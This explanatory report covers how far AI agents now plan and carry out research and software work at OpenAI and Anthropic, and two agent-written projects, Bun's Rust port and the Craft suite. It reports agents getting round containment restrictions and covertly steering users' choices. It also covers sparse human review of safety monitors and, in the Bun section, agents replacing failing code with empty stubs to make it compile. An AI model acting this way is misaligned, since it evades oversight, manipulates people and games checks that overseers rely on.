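# How soon AI systems will plan, test, ship and manufacture with little human involvement

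## What it means for machines to plan work, and how it is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or laboratory equipment. In the simplest arrangement, a person plans the job by breaking it into pieces, giving the agent one piece at a time, and reviewing each result before deciding what to do next. In machine-planned work, the agent receives only a high-level goal, such as "make the app start twice as fast", and decides on the steps and their order.

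Estimates of when such work could run with little human involvement lie more than seventy years apart. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, write that the companies building the most capable models expect to automate their own research completely between 2027 and 2028. Their evidence is a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a post by OpenAI, which is weak support for a claim about what the companies expect. OpenAI's public target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In surveys, AI researchers have put the automation of all human labour in the next century.

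That gap comes partly from real disagreement about speed and partly from people answering different questions. One company could automate its research while hospitals and building sites changed little. And "automated" can mean that a machine does the work, that nobody checks it, or that nobody has to approve it.

### From an idea to a customer

A small company that wants to sell a home air-quality monitor starts by setting a goal, which means deciding to make the monitor, who it is for and what its price will be. Someone then turns the goal into a plan by choosing a sensor chip, splitting the design into a circuit board, a case and a phone app, and working out that the board must be designed before the case, which has to fit around it. Execution is the drawing and coding. Testing means comparing the monitor's readings with a reference instrument and using the app until it breaks. At release,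 a manager approves the product for sale under the company's name, and the company accepts liability for it. Manufacture turns the design into ten thousand monitors.

Any one of these stages can be automated while people still do the others, so the number of people on site is a poor measure of who runs the work. A lights-out factory produces with no workers on site, but engineers may have planned every movement of its machines in advance. An agent could also design the monitor and write the assembly instructions while thirty people solder the boards by hand. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out, but scientists still pick the question.

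### Execution, review and authorisation

Even within a single stage, doing the work, checking it and authorising it are separate jobs. Authorisation means approving a step that is costly or hard to reverse. A mistake in the monitor's app takes a few minutes to fix if a test catches it, but ten thousand boards with the wrong resistor could bankrupt the company. So the owner might leave the coding and most of the checking to agents and still insist on signing the factory order herself.

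Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research divide the work of AI companies in nearly the same way. They add direction-setting, which means deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Their examples of authorisation include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model and weakening the oversight of agents. They interpret the public evidence as showing that the companies have handed over almost all execution to AI and are quickly handing over review, while people still set the broader directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The evidence is patchy because each company chooses what to disclose and reports it in its own units.

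A person's signature doesn't prove that a person made the decision. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which tends to belong to whoever prepares the options. Pistillo and colleagues apply this distinction to AI agents and cite an Anthropic trial in which participants chose, 86% of the time, the option that their agent had covertly been assigned to favour. That figure alone doesn't show how many of them would have chosen the same option anyway, but it is a reason to ask for more than a record of who clicked "approve".

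They propose that a company plant mistakes, such as a sabotaged code change in its agents' output or a bad proposal among those awaiting a manager's approval, and count how often anybody stops them. American airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors this way, but as of November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published equivalent for the human reviewers behind those monitors.

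### Capability, permission and adoption

What a system can do, what its owners let it do and how widely people use it can move at quite different speeds.

Capability is what developers measure most, and even within one company, AI's ability to do research varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on its internal coding agents, estimates that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model). For writing the code that serves a finished model to users, the figure was 25%.

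People decide what an agent is permitted to do, so its permissions don't necessarily reflect its ability. An agent that can watch a training run may or may not hold the credentials to stop it, start another or spend the company's computing budget. Owners can restrict a very able agent out of caution or carelessly give a mediocre one access to everything. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much computing power agents can allocate at their own discretion, separately from how autonomously the agents can work. Permissions also don't always limit what an agent does, since some agents have already got round restrictions that their developers meant to contain them.

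One forecast of when AI agents will be able to build software and another of when organisations will stop buying it could be years apart and both be right. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examines whether organisations now build tools that they used to buy, which allows a fairly clean comparison of capability and adoption. Since 2023, the length of benchmark tasks that leading agents complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days. Over the same period, purchased software gained share in US investment, and tracked installations of commercial products grew. The best evidence that organisations are switching to building is a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents. Those are self-reports, and nobody has measured the spending involved.

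### Automation levels

AI companies and researchers have begun to use a six-step scale to describe how far a task has moved from people to machines. The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. Its entry for computer research scientists was far too vague to track the automation of AI research, so Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks in AI research and development, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated each from 0 to 5. Anthropic has since used the scale with the labels AL0 to AL5.

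| Level | What the AI system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of it and reviews everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces together |
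| AL4, leads | Most of the task, end to end, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves the output |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, end to end | Little or nothing |

Machines begin to plan work at about AL4. At AL3, an engineer working on the air-quality monitor would ask for code that reads a particular chip, then for a function that smooths the readings, and would fit the two together herself. At AL4, she would ask for readings that reach the phone within two seconds. The agent would work out that this requires a new chip driver and a different radio setting, make both changes and test them. She would check in occasionally, redirect the agent if it went wrong, and accept or reject the result.

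Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on Anthropic's figures, describes an AL5 system as one that finds a problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without human involvement. Such an agent would notice customers complaining about slow readings and ship a fix without being asked. Part of the difference between AL4 and AL5 is therefore permission, because a company could keep a system capable of AL5 at AL4 indefinitely by requiring a person to approve each release.

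Epoch AI acknowledges the scale's main weaknesses. The ratings are subjective, and a list based on how people work today could miss progress made in other ways (agents may not need to write each other summary memos). Averages can also mislead. Mint reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with none of the measured work at AL5. Such a figure could mean that AI led a little of the work everywhere, or that it led every step of some lines of research. Pistillo and colleagues regard the second case as effectively an automated loop, and they want companies to flag such lines separately.

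### Time horizons

Unlike automation levels, which rest on somebody's judgement of how work gets done, a time horizon comes from a test. The best-known version is from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. Its researchers collect tasks with a clear criterion for success, mostly in software, and time skilled people on them. Then they let a model attempt the same tasks and record each success or failure.

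Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, with a messy region in between. To summarise this, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 100% and 0%, to the model's success against the logarithm of task length. In symbols, the estimated chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

where $k$ sets how steeply success falls off and $h$ is the length at which the chance is exactly one half. That length $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The logarithm is there because the tasks run from minutes or less to many hours, and a step from one minute to two should count for as much as a step from one hour to two.

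Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has $h$ = 4 hours and $k$ = 1. Its odds of success are then $h/t$. On a four-hour task the odds are even. On a one-hour task they are four to one, or 80%, so the same model has an 80% time horizon of one hour. On a sixteen-hour task it succeeds one time in five. A headline of "four hours" and a headline of "one hour" can thus describe the same system, and somebody who wants to leave the system alone with the work should care more about the second. (Even 80% would be a terrible record for most employees.)

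The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, and the figure does not indicate how long the model can run unattended.

Forecasting from horizons has two limits. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails at, and few long ones are available. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as placing Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The tasks also leave out much of what makes real jobs hard. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with running five projects at once across a million lines of code, without a clear definition of success. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judges the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for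 measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

### Why long jobs fail

Long tasks are harder partly because they have more steps that can fail. Suppose a job has twenty steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, failures are independent, and one failure spoils the job. The probability that the job succeeds is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the probability rises to about 82%.

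The same arithmetic shows how a small gain in reliability can produce a large gain in horizon. An agent that completes each step with 95% reliability has an even chance of finishing a job of 13 or 14 steps. At 99%, the error rate is a fifth as high, and the agent has an even chance of finishing a job about five times as long, at 69 steps.

Real agents can also notice a failure and try again, which makes them much more reliable. If a check after every step catches 80% of failures and never rejects good work, and the agent can retry once, a step's success rate rises from 95% to 98.8% ($0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95$). The twenty-step job then succeeds 79% of the time instead of 36%. With a perfect check, it would succeed 95% of the time. An agent that fails at one step in twenty but catches most of its failures is nearly as reliable as one that fails at one step in a hundred and never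 checks its work.

This works only where the agent can detect the error and undo the step. Rewriting the monitor's app after a failed test takes little effort, but a retry after the factory has made the boards requires making new ones. The assumption that retries and reviews fail independently is also doubtful. An agent that has misunderstood the goal will probably misunderstand it again on the second attempt, and an AI reviewer may well miss the mistake for the same reason the agent made it. Pistillo and colleagues list such shared blind spots among the known weaknesses of AI monitors. People still do a large part of the error correction in most work, and they are slow.

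### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl wrote about the limits of speeding up a computation when only part of it can go faster. His argument applies to any process with stages. If a share $p$ of the total time becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose the monitor takes 100 hours to develop, and agents can take over 80 of those hours and work ten times as fast as people. Those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20, spent on human decisions and checks, don't change, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast agents it would still take 20 hours, so it can never go more than five times as fast.

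Human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Computing power for experiments could also become a more important constraint at OpenAI as other bottlenecks ease, Help Net Security reports.

The ceiling depends heavily on how much of the process stays slow, and experts disagree about that share. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through more productive staff would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean about a 40-fold speed-up of labour and rejects it, guessing that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. Neither figure comes from Amdahl's formula, but under that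 formula a fivefold speed-up would double progress if labour accounts for about 63% of the time the process takes, while a 40-fold speed-up would be needed if labour accounts for 51%. The required speed-up differs eightfold because, at 51%, even an unlimited speed-up of labour would only slightly more than double progress.

So the human stages hold progress back for as long as they remain. They also become steadily more tempting to remove. Before any agents arrived, cutting the 20 human hours from the monitor project would have taken it from 100 hours to 80, a gain of a quarter. After the agents have done their part, the same cut takes it from 28 hours to 8, which is three and a half times faster. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition between AI companies to push them along this path, and they cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human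 input. Within one such session, an infinitely fast agent would save only a fifth of the time, whereas an end to the waiting would make the session five times as fast. (The effect on the whole company is smaller, since one person can keep several sessions going and attend to them in turn.)

Without those people, any mistakes they were catching get through. In the twenty-step job, dropping the check lowers the chance of success from 79% back to 36%. A project that finishes in 8 hours but fails about two times out of three may be worse than one that takes 28 hours.

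## AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic: how much agents do and who decides

OpenAI and Anthropic have handed unusually large parts of their own work to agents, and both now publish figures about it. The companies choose what to measure and sell the agents, so their figures should be compared with each other and with what little outsiders have seen.

### Tasks that agents finish alone

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that in October its agents had completed, on their own, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

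These estimates come from researchers' everyday requests rather than the prepared tasks of a benchmark. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI explained how it judges such requests. An AI agent reviews past work and classifies each task by whether the coding agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. The omission probably favours work that is easy to check, such as fixing a bug, over decisions about which idea to pursue, which may never have a clear outcome.

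Success also varies widely with the kind of work, and agents seem to be better at monitoring and explaining than at building things that other work depends on. The success rate is 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two more of OpenAI's figures: 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. For broader categories of work between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

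A line of research requires writing serving code, launching a run and monitoring it. If the failures were independent, an agent working without help would complete all three about 7% of the time (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.79).

OpenAI's figures also allow a crude estimate of a time horizon, the length of task that agents have an even chance of completing. If the tasks in the two length bands are counted as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, fitting METR's logistic curve gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That would be a doubling roughly every five months, not far from the 129 days for benchmark tasks. But a curve through only two points always fits perfectly, so these estimates are unreliable. Both horizons are also much shorter than the many hours that leading models reach on METR's tasks.

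### What researchers chose to delegate

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could explain part of the rise even if the agents didn't improve. For example, if agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and researchers requested nothing else, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 52% if monitoring went from a fifth of requests to half.

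The success rates may overstate how much agents improved, because researchers may have shifted toward work that agents do well. OpenAI found that agents' output grew in every category of research work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, two of the kinds of work agents do best. But the success rates could also understate the improvement, if researchers who trust their agents more give them harder problems of the same length. OpenAI could settle much of this by giving its October agents the requests from March.

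The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that agents' reliability on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat up to July, but OpenAI writes that success rates "generally increased" from January to July. If Naam is right, nearly all the improvement since March came between August and October, which looks more like a jump than a trend.

The November figures could also have risen while reliability in Naam's sense stayed flat. OpenAI's September success rates include tasks in which a person stepped in, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The November rates count only work agents did on their own. If agents succeeded at 60% of tasks in both March and October, but people stepped in on three-fifths of those successes in March and a quarter in October, unassisted success would rise from 24% to 45%.

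The unassisted rate matters more for judging when people can leave the work to agents, so the November data are a partial answer to Naam. Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled, and the mix of requests would have had to shift a great deal to cause that alone, so it is hard to believe that nothing has improved. But the data don't show a steady trend, and nobody outside OpenAI has repeated the measurement.

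### How much more research

In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures use the list prices outside customers would pay, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. According to Infobae, agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, about 11 times as much as in May. By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen.

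This doesn't mean OpenAI does 11 times as much research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* raised this objection to the September figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown substantially, so it is difficult to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

OpenAI's output has sped up far less than its use of agents. OpenAI keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on this version since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is 17% faster, but the difference could come from the two versions of the index or the different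 periods.

The researchers value the agents highly, though at far less than a factor of 11. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done.

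### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff who worked on pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data) credited people with every idea they considered central. Agents helped implement those ideas.

Some of the pre-training staff for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on the day of the November report, said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on safety monitoring and on post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, credited people with every idea they named for both models.

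This is weak evidence either way, since someone who has an idea an hour into a conversation with an agent may well remember it as their own. But it fits what the staff said about the agents' weaknesses. They thought people were still better at judging which ideas are worth testing, and they complained that the agents' output was sloppy and needed close review before anyone built on it. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

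### How much Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic's main measure is the share of its research and development done at each automation level. Claude led 26% of this work (AL4) in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimate that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, under close human direction.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model that works from written records could easily miss the hour a researcher spent at a whiteboard before she typed her request, and would then credit Claude with planning that she had done. A change in the rating model between February and August could also have produced some of the rise. Having people rate a sample of the same work would be a cheap check on both problems. (OpenAI's success rates, which also depend on an AI classifier, could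 do with the same check.)

Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If the ratio of research Claude leads to research it doesn't keeps multiplying as it did between February and August, from at most 1 to 99 to about 1 to 3, Claude's share passes 90% by February 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that falls between these, with Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Full automation is the most speculative part, because it requires work at AL5, and Anthropic found none in August.

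By November Claude was also writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. That share can't rise much further, and code counts toward it equally whether Claude planned the whole feature or typed out what an engineer had already worked out.

### Execution, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues argue from such figures that people have almost no part left in execution and a shrinking part in review, and they expect the same to happen with decisions. Their claim about execution is too strong. Agents write nearly all the code, but they can't yet be relied on to finish a job without help. At AL3 a person is still closely involved, and OpenAI's agents fail or need help on more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

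They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts (records of an agent's activity). They flag about 100,000 a week, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People review about 50 transcripts a week, which is at most 0.0001% of the total. For OpenAI, the published numbers imply that monitors passed between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding sessions on for review.

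These numbers cover only safety monitoring, the search for agents that deceive, sabotage or break rules. They exclude ordinary review, such as an engineer reading a code change before merging it or a researcher rerunning an experiment after a surprising result. Pistillo and colleagues note that public data on review exist mainly for monitoring, but they leave this qualification out of their headline figure. Anthropic calls human code review a bottleneck, which suggests that its staff look at far more than one piece of work in a million.

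Each transcript also covers only a small amount of work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. If those agents produced all the transcripts, each produced ten to twenty an hour, so a single project could easily account for hundreds.

Pistillo and colleagues have a stronger case in safety monitoring, where they are right that people have handed most of the review to AI. A person sees one of every 2,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag as possibly harmful, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. Reviewing so few might be enough if the filter reliably passes on the worst. But Anthropic has written that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps, so it is unclear how much they miss.

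Their evidence on decisions is the weakest of the three. The rise to 26% doesn't show that Anthropic is increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, as their summary claims, because people still approve the output at AL4. Later in the same report, they write that such go/no-go decisions remain under human control. OpenAI's data also suggest that people still make the decisions, since high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

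Agents have more control over smaller decisions. In one Anthropic project, they designed every experiment, and people did little beyond setting the overall direction. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of the research, but it hasn't said which decisions.

### Two outside checks

Most tests of research agents use narrow tasks with answers that a program can verify, which leaves out the open-ended part of research. Researchers can also send agents' papers to peer review, but overstretched reviewers often disagree. In July 2026 a group of researchers tried an alternative they call a shadow evaluation. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave agents the central question of each, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' original authors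 then graded what the agents produced.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help, and the authors rejected both results. This matches what OpenAI's researchers said about judgement. But the evidence covers only two papers, and the companies have released stronger models since. An author who spent months on a question may also judge someone else's approach to it harshly.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, tested the claim that AI is already speeding up the company's progress. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

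The estimate depends mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for around 80% of it. By that estimate, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls the 80% share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

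Anthropic's staff told METR that the doubled pace came mainly from AI assistance and much less from fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Users of the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence.

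Even if the poll answers were accurate, the overall pace could have only doubled. Under Amdahl's law, making human work twelve times faster doubles the overall pace when that work takes up about 55% of the time. It seems more likely that the self-reports were inflated, particularly since OpenAI's researchers valued their agents much less when they had to name something they would give up.

METR's doubling also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic also had the right to redact the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish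 defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access and free use of their models.

In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of a weak staff survey. METR also found that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

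### Has Anthropic met its own definition?

In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. On 2 November, in an amendment to the registration statement for its stock-market listing, it said that it may soon meet the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, wrote that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of METR's report and the policy.

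These statements differ less than they seem to. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Estimates based on released models will always be some months out of date. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so its data also can't show whether Anthropic's acceleration is above or below 2 times.

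The phrase "attributable to AI" also matters, because if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has not doubled it. Companies use registration statements to warn investors about what might happen, so "may soon" is not a measurement. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to the policy.

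### What the target dates mean

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it declared the goal met. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition includes no success rate. A month later, agents completed only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help, so the milestone means that agents can sometimes do such work when a person directs them. They could not be relied on to finish a week's work unsupervised.

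OpenAI wants to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The system could advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) under human supervision, and each improvement would help produce the next. That sounds like AL4 across much of the research process. OpenAI hasn't specified how much of its research the system would have to do, or how often it would have to succeed.

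Under OpenAI's March 2028 target, therefore, people still supervise the research. Pistillo and colleagues come close to overlooking this when they count OpenAI among the companies that expect a complete handoff by 2028, meaning that nobody directs, executes, reviews or authorises the work. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

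The only sources cited for Anthropic are Jack Clark's newsletters, with no company target. The closest thing to a target is the acceleration threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy, which has no date. The threshold measures how fast the models improve, so Anthropic could meet it with people still approving every training run.

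## Bun and the Craft suite: large programs written by agents in days

Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their agents consists of percentages that outsiders can't check. Two software projects from 2026 gave outsiders more to inspect. In May, agents moved Bun, a widely used program, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Within five weeks of the port, Anthropic was shipping the new Bun inside a commercial product. In the autumn, agents and hundreds of volunteers wrote the Craft suite, twelve applications that imitate products such as Photoshop and Excel, in 12 days. Craft's developers rated their applications about half ready for real work.

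### Why Bun needed a port

Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version by hand in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they free something too early or twice, it can crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes a steady stream of these bugs. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of them before the program runs.

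Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate its 535,496 lines by hand, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. Such projects also tend to overrun because the original keeps changing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was testing his employer's product, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He has an interest in reporting good results, but the code is public and other people have run it.

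### How Sumner divided the work

Before any agent wrote code, Sumner decided that the agents would convert the whole program at once and that the Rust would follow the structure of the Zig as closely as possible, with improvements left for later. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory and recorded their answers in a table. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.

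Over the next 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. Each workflow was a loop in which one agent wrote code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled cleanly but would have freed memory while another part of the program was still using it.

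Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo each other's work, and Sumner had to ban the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that compiled, and the agents replaced functions containing errors with empty stubs. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped writing stubs within hours. He generally corrected the agents' instructions and reran the loop instead of repairing code by hand.

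Once the files existed, the compiler found about 16,000 errors, which became the agents' task list. After fixing those, the agents got Bun's basic commands to run and then turned to its tests, which make over a million checks on each operating system. The Bun team had written the tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. Two days after the first run on the team's build servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May all the tests passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code.

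He can't have read all of it. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, so he would have had to read nearly 3,000 an hour without sleeping. He read many files side by side with the Zig originals and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. (Some teams go further and merge code that no person has read.)

### What it cost and what broke

The model usage before the merge would have cost an outside customer about $165,000, excluding Sumner's time and the team's later work. Employing three engineers for a year would probably cost several times as much. Sumner says the team would never have done the port by hand, so it is better seen as an extra project than as a year of labour saved.

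By 8 July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an agent translated a Zig check into a Rust check that disappears from the finished program, along with an instruction inside it that updated a list of files. Another agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. The agent noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the real number, but none did. The placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

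The new version also fixed 128 bugs. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Some of the gains came from the team's work after the port.

A faithful port keeps the original's design, including its mistakes. The agents copied at least one old counting error into the Rust code. Sumner doesn't blame Zig for Bun's bugs, and Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner used to jump into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre engineering results.

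The count of 19 also predates the first stable release. Nearly eight weeks after the merge, the team still offered the Rust version of Bun only as a preview. It had spent part of that time on eleven rounds of AI security review and on testing Bun with random inputs to find crashes. Anthropic adopted the port sooner, using it in Claude Code, its coding agent, from 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, when the latest public release was 1.3.14.

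### Twelve applications in twelve days

The software engineer Brandon Thomas started the Craft suite out of frustration with Adobe's cancellation fees. His project, ArtCraft, used Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate seven Adobe products, three from Microsoft Office, the design program AutoCAD and the audio editor Pro Tools. Malo and colleagues counted 11,760 commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.6 million lines of Rust in 12 days of public history. At least 61% of the commits list an AI system as co-author. Every application includes a file instructing agents to work autonomously and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords.

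By 12 October, 876 outsiders had proposed code changes to the Craft suite and 2,075 had reported problems or requested features, although Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, attributes the suite to a lone developer.

The project's own roadmaps labelled nine applications alpha and three pre-alpha, with a median readiness of 50%. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* (2026) describes LightCraft, the imitation of Lightroom, as surprisingly advanced. But LightCraft couldn't import photos directly from the tester's camera and lacked colour profiles for the camera. Its standard sharpening looked harsh, and when asked to select a cat, it produced a radial mask. Mint's *What is ArtCraft?* adds that PhotoCraft, the Photoshop imitation, doesn't support Photoshop's plug-ins or scripts.

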